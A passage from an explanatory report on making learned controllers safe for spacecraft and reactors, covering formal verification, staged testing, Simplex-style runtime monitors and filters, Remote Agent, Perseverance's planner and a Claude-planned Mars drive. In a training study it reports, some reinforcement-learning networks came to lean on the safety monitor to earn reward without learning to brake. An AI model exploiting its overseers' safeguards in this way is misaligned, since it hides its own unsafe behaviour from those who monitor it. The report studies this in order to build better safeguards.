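| Spacecraft docking in a plane | 4 | 40 seconds | Undecided | Proved by none |

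The quadrotor is the largest aerospace problem in these results for which a tool proved the requirement, and CORA took 33 seconds to do so. The two columns can differ because replacing smooth motion with fixed steps changes the mathematical problem. A check at fixed steps can also miss a violation between commands, so *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also bounds a docking craft's motion between them.

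Docking defeated the tools although it has the fewest variables. Its requirement limits the craft's speed in metres per second to

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance in metres

The craft may start anywhere between 70 and 106 metres from the target along each of two axes, moving at up to 0.28 metres a second along each. In the closest and fastest starting state, it is 99 metres from the target and moving at 0.396 metres a second, just under the limit of 0.403. A calculation that overestimates the speed there by more than 0.007 metres a second cannot prove that the craft meets the requirement. In the attitude problem, each variable's starting range is only 0.01 wide. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's simulated docking runs looked stable, while its calculated range "explodes over time". The number of variables is therefore a poor measure of a problem's difficulty unless the starting range and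 time period are also given.

Training a network on whole sets of states can make it easier to verify. The competition's robot navigation problem has two controllers of the same size, one trained this way and one trained in the ordinary way. CORA verified the first in 2 seconds and the second in 412.

Engineers can avoid following the loop step by step if they find a certificate, a function V of the state that falls at every step. In the halving example, V = x² works, because each step divides V by four whatever x is. One check then covers any number of steps. A certificate can also limit the time needed. If each step multiplies V by at most ρ, V starts no higher than c, and V is always at least α times the squared size of the state, then the state is within a distance r of its target after n steps once

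ρⁿ · c ≤ α · r²

With ρ = 1/4, c = 1, α = 1 and r = 0.02, this takes six steps. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a bound of this form for docking and checks the proof by computer in exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. But the docking model puts no limit on thrust, so the proof may not hold for a real spacecraft, whose thrust is limited.

Finding V for a neural controller is difficult. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a loop in which training proposes a controller and certificate, a solver searches for states that violate the conditions, and further training tries to remove those violations. The researchers chose the smallest networks for which this loop would finish in a reasonable time. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports a proof that a spacecraft steered by a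 neural network in two dimensions would always dock and never crash if it started anywhere in a bounded region. It also reports that current methods are limited to small sets of observations and actions and fairly simple dynamics.

*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes* relies on 500 simulated runs to judge safety for planar docking with rotation, which has six state variables. Safety is even harder to prove when a controller uses camera images. *Closing the Loop* describes earlier work on a car's emergency braking that replaced the camera with an image-generating network. That work left 39 per cent of the possible states neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe.

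None of the 12 competition problems is a reactor, and nobody seems to have published a comparable proof for a learned reactor controller. A simple reactor model might have 11 variables: the power, six groups of delayed neutrons, two temperatures, and the amounts of iodine and xenon. The quadrotor has at least as many. The larger obstacle is the length of time the proof must cover, because xenon, which absorbs neutrons, builds up and decays over many hours. At one command a second, ten hours is 36,000 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. A certificate might cover that many steps, but someone would first have to find one.

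The 2021 overview *Neural Network Verification in Control* listed the number of variables, computing time and loose bounds as open problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale as a challenge. Verification tools have improved, but for now they suit small networks with narrow tasks, and their proofs hold only if the model of the machine being controlled is correct.

### Testing in stages

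For larger problems, engineers test the controller in a loop with a simulator and replace simulated parts with real ones in stages. The tests that need the fewest resources come first because engineers can run them thousands of times. The table is based on the stages that Hobbs and colleagues describe for spacecraft.

| Stage | Real parts | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | None | Poor reward function, unsafe responses to unusual conditions |
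| Detailed simulation | None | Trouble with actuator limits or between subsystems |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Flight computer | Missed deadlines, wrong units or message formats |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Flight computer, control electronics, some sensors and actuators | Delays, noise, faulty connections between components |
| Physical emulation | Moving mock-up of the craft | Trouble with camera images, docking contact or real disturbances |
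| Flight or plant trial | Everything | Wrong assumptions about the real environment |

Testing a controller in a closed loop, where its commands affect later measurements, can reveal a serious fault that replaying recorded measurements would hide. For example, if a controller corrects 95 per cent of the error it measured one step earlier, the error swings back and forth but dies away. If the commands are 10 per cent too strong, the controller corrects 104.5 per cent, and the swings grow by about 2 per cent a step, doubling after some 30 steps. With recorded measurements, the same fault would only make each command look 10 per cent too large.

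Stress testing is best done in the simple simulation, where runs take the least computing time. If a crash requires three independent conditions that each occur in one run in 100, random testing will produce all three together about once in a million runs. A search program instead scores each run by how close it came to a limit, then tries variations of the runs that came closest. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to choose the disturbances and rewards it for causing failures with reasonably likely ones. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of values for any two settings. Ten settings with five values each have almost ten million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. Neither method can find a failure that depends on something missing from the simulator.

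In the team's own test campaign for a small satellite, the processor stage exposed an error in how the attitude commands were calculated. The hardware stage used a copy of the satellite's control board to drive real reaction wheels, but the team did not inject any faults or measure the force the wheels produced. A test like this can confirm that the wheels spin at the commanded speeds, but it might not detect a wheel mounted the wrong way round.

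In physical emulation, robotic arms or drones copy the craft's motion at a reduced scale. If one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a one-centimetre error corresponds to ten metres, so the controller faces much more noise than it would in orbit. Success is therefore good evidence of robustness, but a failure may be due more to the laboratory than to the controller.

A flight rarely begins in exactly the state engineers simulated. Hobbs and colleagues therefore use ground tests to predict trends and limits, and after the flight they rerun the simulations from the actual starting state. If the results differ from the flight data, engineers need to correct the simulator before using it to support claims about later flights.

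A reactor team can follow a similar order, from a plant simulator to a test with real control electronics and a rod drive. It can then run the new controller in shadow mode, beside the existing one, with the new controller's commands recorded but not carried out. This exposes the controller to real sensors and plant conditions at little risk. Like replayed data, though, it doesn't show how the reactor would respond to the commands. The team can test that only by letting the controller move a rod, and the safest place to do that first is a low-power research reactor, which has little decay heat to remove.

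## Runtime limits and backup controllers

Engineers can prove little about a large neural network, and their tests can miss rare failures, so a learned controller may still give a dangerous command in operation. Runtime assurance adds an independent monitor that checks the controller's commands while the machine runs and changes or replaces unsafe ones.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) cites a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan, whose title describes Simplex as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it is running. As with new control software, engineers cannot be sure that a neural network is safe.

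A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, a simpler trusted backup and a monitor. At every control step:

1. The untrusted controller outputs a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine within its limits from that state, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and sends the backup's command instead.

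The monitor works the same way whatever is inside the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), points out that verifying the safeguard therefore gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. This is an advantage for neural networks, because retraining one undermines its earlier test results.

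The tutorial's main example is a system on F-16 fighter jets in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Spacecraft already have a similar safeguard in safe mode, which *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, a paper on the US Air Force research programme STARS, calls a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. But safe mode interrupts the mission, and the STARS researchers wanted safeguards that would let a satellite continue its task.

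### A speed limit for docking

A monitor must act before the spacecraft breaks a limit. A craft one metre from its target, for example, may already be moving too fast to avoid hitting it. The tutorial therefore separates allowed states, in which the craft has broken no limit, from safe states, in which it can also avoid breaking one later. The monitor has to keep the craft in a safe state.

Suppose a craft can brake at a = 0.05 m/s² and is d = 10 metres from its target. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the highest safe speed is

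v = √(2ad) = √(2 × 0.05 × 10) = 1 m/s

If the brakes take τ = 1 second to respond, the craft first travels a distance vτ at its old speed. The limit then comes from vτ + v²/(2a) = d, which gives

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ ≈ 0.95 m/s

This assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the untrusted controller could accelerate at 0.05 m/s² during that second, the limit would be about 0.90 m/s.

An error in the measured distance has a larger effect. Suppose the sensor reads 10 metres when the true distance is 8. The monitor allows 0.95 m/s, and the craft needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the target. If the sensor overestimates the distance by ε, the speed at impact is

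√(2aε) = √(2 × 0.05 × 2) ≈ 0.45 m/s

The docking studies described below treat contact at more than 0.2 m/s as a crash. With these brakes, the distance error would have to be under 0.4 metres to keep the impact below that speed.

Engineers can allow for the error by subtracting its largest expected value from each reading. With a 2-metre margin, the speed limit falls to about 0.85 m/s at a reading of 10 metres and to zero at 2 metres, so the craft could never dock. The craft needs either a sensor that becomes more accurate as it approaches or a rule that permits slow contact.

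No reasonable margin would have prevented DART's collision, because its navigation data put the target 130 metres away when it hit. With the brakes in this example, the formula would have allowed 3.6 m/s at that distance, and DART was moving at only 1.5 m/s.

### Switching and filtering

A switching monitor, such as Simplex, replaces the whole command. In the docking example it would do nothing until the craft reached the speed limit and then brake as hard as possible. A filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the craft safe, which often means braking earlier and more gently.

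Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. Leaving out the delay, a suitable function for docking is h = 2ad − v². The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as less of it remains, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, give the condition in a more general form, with an increasing function of h in place of α·h.

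Let u be the commanded braking, with negative values for acceleration. The distance falls at rate v and the speed at rate u, so dh/dt = 2v(u − a), and the condition becomes

u ≥ a − α·h / (2v)

With α = 0.1 per second and a distance of 10 metres, h is 0.75 at 0.5 m/s and the bound is −0.025 m/s², so the network may still accelerate at up to 0.025 m/s². At 0.8 m/s, the craft must brake at 0.0275 m/s² or more, so if the network commands no braking, the filter changes the command to 0.0275 m/s². At 1 m/s, the craft must brake at the full 0.05 m/s². As long as h is not negative, the bound never exceeds a, so the brakes can deliver what the filter requires.

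With several limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the command closest to the network's that meets every condition. The STARS researchers handled 14 limits at once for satellites flying near each other, including limits on motion, power and temperature. A limit on total fuel use did not fit the barrier form, so they enforced it by switching. Limits can also conflict, for example when a satellite must turn towards the Sun to charge its battery but keep a sensor pointed away from the Sun. The programme's prototype interface let operators rank the limits by priority.

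Switching monitors can flip rapidly between controllers, which engineers call chatter. For example, the backup brakes until the state is safe, the network then accelerates, and the backup has to brake again. According to the tutorial, this can wear out actuators. One remedy is to latch the backup, so that it stays in control until a separate release condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

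### Recovery and handing over the task

In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery from reversion. A recovery safeguard prevents a particular harm, such as a collision, but cannot do the controller's job. A reversionary safeguard switches to another controller that can complete the job. Recovery is enough for a docking craft, which can back away and try again, but a planetary lander needs reversion because it has to land.

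Dunlap and colleagues rank the responses for a docking craft by severity. A filter first corrects individual commands. If that is not enough or a fault occurs, a latched backup flies the craft to a parking orbit around the target, where it can stay without using fuel. The craft enters safe mode only as a last resort.

The available safeguards also depend on which layer of control the monitor can reach. If a network only sets waypoints, such as target attitudes, the monitor can change the waypoints or switch to another source, but it cannot adjust the wheel commands that follow. According to the 2026 framework, safeguards at this level tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed.

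### Four safeguards on one docking problem

The docking formula defines the safe states in advance, but engineers often cannot find such a formula for a more complicated machine. In that case, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state at every step and check that the machine stays within the limits. This takes more computing, and the effect of small errors in the model grows as the simulation runs further ahead.

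Dunlap and colleagues compared both methods, each with switching and with filtering, in a simulated docking. A 12-kilogram craft started 9.85 kilometres from its target, with thrusters that could push with up to 1 newton along each axis. Its speed could not exceed 10 m/s along any axis, and its total speed in metres per second could not exceed

0.2 + 0.0041 × distance in metres

The untrusted controller was a conventional, aggressively tuned controller that broke the limits when used without a safeguard. All four safeguards kept the craft within the limits. The table gives their average computing times over 100 simulations, as multiples of the fastest safeguard's time.

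| How the monitor finds safe states | Switching | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Formula worked out in advance | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Simulation of the backup | 11.31 | 13.33 |

Switching with a simulated backup also produced chatter. The researchers recommend using a formula wherever one exists, switching for slow processors, and filtering for real operations if the computer is fast enough. The table gives only relative times, so it does not show which methods would run in time on a flight processor.

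The problem was also fairly easy for a safeguard, because the thrusters could brake at 0.083 m/s², about twice the maximum of 0.041 m/s² needed to follow the speed limit down from 10 m/s. The paper describes no sensor errors or thruster faults, so it gives little evidence of how well the four methods would work with them.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a filter

A safeguard can also run while a network is training, which keeps the machine safe during trial and error. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined how this affects what the network learns. They trained 880 networks in simulation to balance a pendulum or to dock in two or three dimensions. They used two learning algorithms, repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, and tested every finished network 100 times, with the safeguard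 on and off.

In the docking tasks, the craft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from the target. It succeeded if it came within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The table shows the average success rates for one of the algorithms, trained with a switching safeguard that simulated the backup.

| Task | Penalty for interventions during training | Success, safeguard on | Success, safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|
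| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Many networks in the first row had become dependent on the safeguard, which braked for them throughout training and so let them earn their reward without learning to slow down. A small penalty for each intervention made this less likely but did not always prevent it. Chance also played a large part, because some networks in a group became dependent while others with different random seeds did not. Each row covers only ten networks, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the fall from 92 to 34 per cent is too large to ignore.

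The networks that did consistently well had trained without a safeguard and lost points for breaking limits. A simulated crash does no damage, so there is little need for a safeguard in simulation unless it improves learning. Safeguards matter much more when a network trains on real hardware. Switching with a formula worked best among the safeguards, and Hamilton and colleagues think this is because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the network more room to explore.

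They are also sceptical of earlier claims for safe training methods. When they tried to replicate published studies, they found comparisons that unfairly favoured the safe method, for instance by giving it easier starting conditions. Almost all of the reported improvement disappeared once they corrected for this.

### The safety cage

The ECSS machine learning handbook recommends a broader arrangement called a safety cage, a set of rules around a learned function that triggers a safe response when a limit is passed. The limits lie short of the catastrophic states, leaving a warning zone in which there is still time to act. Some rules block a change, for example by rejecting a command to raise the pressure in a propellant pipe above its limit. Others force a change, for example by starting a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. A cage can include conventional software, an electrical cut-off switch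 or a person with a veto.

In one of the handbook's examples, a spacecraft uses a neural network to estimate its distance from a target in camera images. A Kalman filter calculates a range of plausible distances, and an estimate outside that range raises an alarm. The spacecraft can then rely on its other sensors or move away. But the calculated range may be wrong instead, as when Hitomi's software rejected its star tracker, so the runtime check needs either a third source of data or a response that is safe whichever one is wrong.

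The handbook advises engineers not to "mitigate ML with more ML", because a second learned model may add new ways to fail. It recommends conventional software for the cage. For more critical functions, it suggests running the cage on hardware that shares as little as possible with the network. The cage must also meet a high standard. If a function's failure could lose the mission, engineers can place the learned software one criticality class lower by adding a software backup, but the backup then takes the higher class.

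A system can also pass through unsafe states during a handover to the backup. Suppose a spacecraft approaches at 0.5 m/s and has to turn 180 degrees before its main thruster can slow it. At 2 degrees per second, the turn takes 90 seconds, and the craft travels 45 metres before it begins to brake. The monitor therefore has to include the turn in its prediction.

Engineers must also choose how strict to make the runtime limits. If they are too strict, the network can do little that conventional software could not, but if they are too loose, dangerous commands get through. The handbook suggests penalising a network during training when it approaches the limits, which fits the finding that penalties reduce its dependence on them.

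### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A rule can catch a command that would break a known limit, but it does not detect when the network is in a situation its training did not cover. Out-of-distribution monitors check for this by comparing current inputs with the training data. The simplest kind checks whether each input value lies within the range seen in training, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

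In docking, for example, distance and speed normally fall together. A craft that is far away and fast is familiar, while one that is close and fast is not. Suppose x and y are the two inputs, scaled so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between them. A common measure of how unusual a pair is, called the Mahalanobis distance, is

D = √((x² − 2r·x·y + y²) / (1 − r²))

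With r = 0.9, a craft that is far and fast (x = 2, y = 2) scores about 2.1. One that is close and fast (x = −2, y = 2) scores about 8.9, although neither input is unusual by itself. A monitor with a threshold of 4 would flag only the second.

Hobbs and colleagues used a different kind of monitor, called a watchdog. It reads the values passed between the network's layers and uses a statistical model, fitted to simulated runs, to predict the chance that the network will meet its requirements. A separate score shows whether the situation resembles those runs. When the team applied the watchdog to data from orbit, it gave several minutes' warning of a missed pointing requirement. The statistical model may not account for anything the simulations left out.

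An input's familiarity is not a reliable guide to whether the resulting command is safe. The false reading of 10 metres in the docking example would look ordinary. Monitors can also raise too many false alarms. One that checks once a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal inputs raises 864 a day. Requiring ten flags in a row would remove many of them, but a craft moving at 0.95 m/s travels 9.5 metres in those ten seconds. These monitors are therefore more useful for slow decisions, or for switching to a cautious controller early, than as the last defence against a collision.

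### How a reactor's protection system differs

A reactor's protection system also guards against a bad controller, but it acts on measurements alone and ignores the controller's commands.

| | Runtime monitor | Out-of-distribution monitor | Reactor protection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The next command and its predicted effect | Whether inputs resemble the training data | Power, temperature, pressure and similar readings |
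| What it depends on | A model of the machine | A representative set of training data | Limits set well below the point of damage |
| Response | Changes or replaces the command | Raises an alarm or switches controller | Shuts the reactor down |
| What it can miss | Dangers that the model leaves out | A bad response to a familiar input | Harm that shows in none of its readings |

The protection system doesn't need a prediction because its designers leave a margin between the limit and the point of damage. Suppose the limit is 110 per cent of full power and the rods take two seconds to have an effect. Power that is rising by 1 per cent of full power a second will reach 112 per cent before it falls, while power rising by 10 per cent a second will reach 130 per cent. The designers must therefore know the fastest rise that a control fault could cause. A rod motor with a low top speed helps to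 limit this rise, whatever command a learned controller sends.

The two kinds of guard also treat doubtful readings differently. The F-16 system must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because pulling up on false information could cause a crash. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down when a reading is doubtful. A docking monitor is more like the F-16 system, because braking on a false alarm uses fuel and may push the spacecraft off its approach path.

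A reactor could have both a filter within the control system and a separate protection system. The filter might hold a learned controller below 105 per cent of full power, so that the protection system would rarely have to shut the reactor down. But if the filter used the control system's own power detector, drift in that detector would affect both the controller and the filter, so the filter could not replace the protection system.

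### What a guard cannot make up for

In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues present verified guards as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, but they say that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

A runtime guard needs a safe state that the machine can reach in time. A spacecraft near another satellite can move to a parking orbit, but a lander or a reactor's cooling system has no equivalent option.

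It needs an accurate model as well as trustworthy sensors. In the docking example, if the distance reading is correct but the thrusters are a fifth weaker than the model assumes, a craft that starts braking from the 0.95 m/s limit hits the target at about 0.43 m/s. Engineers can assume weaker thrusters from the start, but this lowers the speed limit. They also have to test the backup, as the loss of Hitomi showed.

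Even a perfect safeguard does not ensure that the controller completes its task. For example, a craft that hovers 100 metres from its target stays within the speed limit but never docks. In the 3D docking tests, networks trained without a penalty succeeded only half the time with the safeguard on. If a mission has to succeed, engineers need evidence of the network's performance as well as a safeguard.

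Interventions also have drawbacks. The F-16 system's designers prioritized doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot over preventing collisions. They aimed for the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

Frequent interventions also make an accident more likely. Suppose the guard fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the network gives a dangerous command in one approach out of 100, about one approach in 100,000 ends in a crash. If the network has come to depend on the guard and needs it in every approach, about one in 1,000 ends in a crash, which is a hundred times the risk. Engineers should therefore test a network with the guard off as well as on, because good results with it on can hide this dependence.

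## Planners and language models that issue commands

People and software can often take hours to check a planner's schedule, while a runtime guard may have only a fraction of a second to check a command. NASA first let a planner run a deep-space probe in 1999, and in December 2025 a rover on Mars followed routes planned by a generative model.

### How a model-based planner works

In model-based autonomy, engineers describe what each part of the spacecraft does and which conditions must hold, and general-purpose software uses that description to work out the steps that programmers write out in conventional flight software. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent, a system of this kind that NASA tested on its Deep Space 1 probe. The system had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis component called Livingstone.

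The planner received goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and searched for a schedule that met them. One rule in its model required the engine to be on standby immediately before and after thrusting and the craft to point in a constant direction throughout, and set the power needed for thrusting at 2,416 watts. If another goal required a picture of an asteroid, the planner had to add a turn towards the asteroid and a turn back. When the schedule ran out of time or power, the planner backtracked, withdrawing an earlier choice and trying another.

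With b options at each of n decisions, there are bⁿ possible plans, so three options at each of 20 decisions give about 3.5 billion. The constraints rule out most of these early, and engineers add rules of thumb about what to try first, but the search time still varies from problem to problem. Remote Agent took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan on a 20-megahertz processor that it shared with other software.

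The executive broke each task down into commands and checked the results. If a task needed the camera on and the camera went off, the executive tried to turn it on again.

Livingstone searched for the most likely set of faults that fitted all the readings. Suppose the executive turns on a switch. A status sensor then shows "off", but a current sensor shows that current is flowing. The switch and the two sensors each have a one in 1,000 chance of having failed. If the switch has failed, the current sensor must have failed too, and the chance of both is one in a million. A failed status sensor explains both readings by itself, so it is the more likely diagnosis. Livingstone used the same model to find a repair. If every repair failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the craft on standby and requested a new one.

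The model also included an "unknown failure" mode for each part, which fitted any behaviour the engineers had not listed. Livingstone could therefore report that a part had failed without identifying how.

### What readable models leave open

These methods suited spacecraft because engineers could read the model. Someone who knows the ion engine can check the figure of 2,416 watts and correct it without touching the search software. The models were also fairly coarse. Livingstone required only the direction in which each thruster turned the craft, not how strongly, so later measurements seldom changed the model. The approach also reduced the work of designing fail-operational behaviour. Designers had previously worked out each response by hand, so they usually reserved it for critical events such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn.

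A readable rule can still be wrong, and correct rules can combine badly. The planner's testers assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Another problem arose only with certain combinations of the engine's start-up time, the length of the first turn and the time until the next navigation pictures. The test generator covered every pair of settings but not every combination of three, so it could not reliably find this problem. Over two years the team filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner. Of those 233, about 45 per cent concerned the planner's model and fewer than 10 per cent its search engine.

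The planner also sometimes ran out of search time. When the mission shortened the main test from six days to two, the schedule lost its slack, and the planner could spend all its time on dead ends. The team redesigned the scenario to avoid the worst cases and tested 88 starting times, chosen around the moments when the structure of the plan would change. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the planner would still have found no plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times. The team accepted this risk and prepared procedures for it.

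### The Remote Agent Experiment

Deep Space 1 left Earth in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. Remote Agent was to control its ion engine, camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches, while the ordinary flight software ran underneath. One command, from the ground or from the onboard fault protection, could switch Remote Agent off. The team had planned a 12-hour rehearsal, but another fault put the spacecraft in safe mode on 6 May 1999 and used up the rehearsal time, so they went straight to the two-day test.

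The Remote Agent experiment began on 17 May. Muscettola (2000), in *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth*, calls its planner the first to operate in interplanetary space. Engineers watching the telemetry soon saw the planner's search follow a different path from the one in ground tests. The plan was correct, and they later found that the spacecraft held a different file of target asteroids from the one used in the tests. The unfamiliar behaviour had made even the developers uneasy, and Bernard and colleagues admit that this discomfort resembled the objections of autonomy's critics.

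The team simulated a camera power switch that was stuck on. Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off and, when that failed, made a new plan that left it on. It then turned the spacecraft, took navigation pictures and started the engine.

At about 7 a.m. the next day, some 20 hours into the test, engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not stopped the engine on time. The plan had stalled, but the spacecraft appeared to be in no danger. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the test, with about 70 per cent of its objectives met.

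By late afternoon the team had found the error and written a correction. They also designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it overnight. Mission managers approved the scenario but refused the correction, because it had not been tested enough and the error was unlikely to recur within six hours. Their decision was sensible, since the error was rare and everyone understood it, while the correction might have introduced new ones. The team had become similarly cautious before the flight, when its own review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes.

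The second run, on 21 May, met the remaining objectives despite another fault. Remote Agent never received a message about the ion engine's state, so its record of that state became wrong and it stopped the start-up sequence, which did no harm. Bernard and colleagues write that repeating such messages at intervals would have prevented the problem.

The experiment also included a simulated sensor failure and a thruster that appeared stuck off. According to McHale, Remote Agent diagnosed a fault in the sensor rather than in the device it was measuring, and switched to a different set of thrusters. NASA counted all the objectives as met, but most required only that a capability, such as replanning after a failure, work in flight. They therefore provide little evidence of how often Remote Agent would fail on a long mission.

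### Two tasks waiting for each other

The stalled plan came from a timing error between two tasks in the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the code. The first task repeated these steps:

1. Compare a counter of events with the value recorded last time.
2. If the counter has not changed, sleep until the next event.
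3. Record the new value and send a signal to the second task.

The second task produced the events, but only after receiving the signal. If an event arrived between steps 1 and 2, the first task was already set to sleep, so it missed the event and waited for another, while the second task waited for a signal that never came. Programmers call this a deadlock. The remedy is to make steps 1 and 2 a critical section, during which no other task may run.

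Such errors are hard to find by testing. This one had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests. If the gap between the steps lasts ten microseconds and the event can arrive at any moment within a second, the chance of a deadlock is one in 100,000 per pass. A test of 5,000 passes on the ground would then have about a 95 per cent chance of missing it. The real chance also depends on what else the processor is doing, which may differ between the ground and space.

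A model checker is a program that examines every order in which the tasks' steps can occur. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run tries only one of them. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues used a model checker called SPIN on another part of the executive. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which SPIN could search in seconds. Using SPIN, they found five errors. One had the same pattern as the later deadlock, and they suggested the same remedy for it. After this analysis ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight. The analysts had not been assigned to cover the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so.

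After the deadlock, the group spent a weekend trying to find the error without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled these lines and had demonstrated the deadlock by Sunday. Members of both teams had noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error, so the exercise is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that one would find an unfamiliar error in the full program.

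The Remote Agent team had concentrated its tests on the models and expected those tests to cover the underlying software as well. Bernard and colleagues concluded that developers should formally check that software before building models on it. Because the software stays the same from mission to mission, several missions can share the cost of checking it.

### From Earth orbit to Perseverance

NASA continued this work on EO-1, an Earth-observing satellite launched in 2000. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports a Livingstone experiment on board and a test in which software scanned an Antarctic volcano with a heat-sensitive camera, then focused by itself on the lava pool at the summit. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that EO-1 and a later satellite, IPEX, used a planner called CASPER, which developers tested with typical, extreme and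 random settings.

The Perseverance rover has regularly used an onboard planner since 5 October 2023. Earlier Mars rovers followed a fixed timetable with generous margins. On the Curiosity rover, activities used on average 28 per cent less than planned, and the rover could do little with the time and energy left over. Perseverance instead receives a list of activities with their priorities and constraints, and schedules them itself.

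Its planner uses a much simpler search than Remote Agent's. It takes the activities in order of priority, puts each in the first suitable place it finds, and never moves it afterwards. Suppose activity A needs an hour between 10:00 and 12:00, and the lower-priority activity B needs the hour from 10:00 to 11:00. The planner may put A at 10:00 and leave B out, although both would fit if A started at 11:00. In return, the computing time has a clear limit. If each of 20 activities has 50 possible starting times, the planner makes at most 1,000 checks. The designers chose this method because the planner shares a 133-megahertz processor with other flight software.

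A quick search also allows frequent replanning. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports 6,917 scheduling cycles over 429 Martian days, or about 16 a day. At Remote Agent's pace, 16 searches would take at least 13 hours. Between cycles, a second program starts activities earlier if the previous ones finish early, or delays them if, for example, a motor is still too cold.

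JPL introduced the planner in stages. The planner first controlled the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities, then managed sleep and heating, and then ran a full day of real work. In regular use, it could at first change the timing of activities but not their order. JPL later let it reorder them and add optional ones. By January 2025 it had carried out 257 plans and 7,810 activities. The new system, including its ground tools, accounted for 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports between its first use and March 2025, and none forced a return to fixed timetables. These are JPL's own figures, but they cover more than a year of routine operation, whereas Remote Agent ran for only a few days.

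Some of the anomalies came from inconsistent models of the rover's power use. The ground model usually predicts a lower battery charge than the rover has, which wastes energy but is safe. Overestimating the charge could drain the battery. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes ground tools that predict the onboard schedule using the same core algorithm. This should make their predictions accurate, but the tools may also reproduce the planner's errors.

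### Mars drives planned by a generative model

Perseverance's onboard planner sets when a drive starts, but people on Earth normally choose the route by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover's own navigation software steers around obstacles between them. For two drives in December 2025, JPL used Claude, a generative model made by Anthropic, to choose the waypoints.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the inputs as orbital images and terrain slope data. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. The self-criticism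 may have improved the route, but it was not an independent check because the same model planned and reviewed the route.

JPL then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. This tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software and predicted the rover's position and any hazards on the way. Human drivers also reviewed the route. They divided it more finely at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which showed more clearly in pictures taken from the ground that the model had not seen. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. JPL writes that the model created the route without input from human planners, which seems to refer to the first version rather than the one the rover received.

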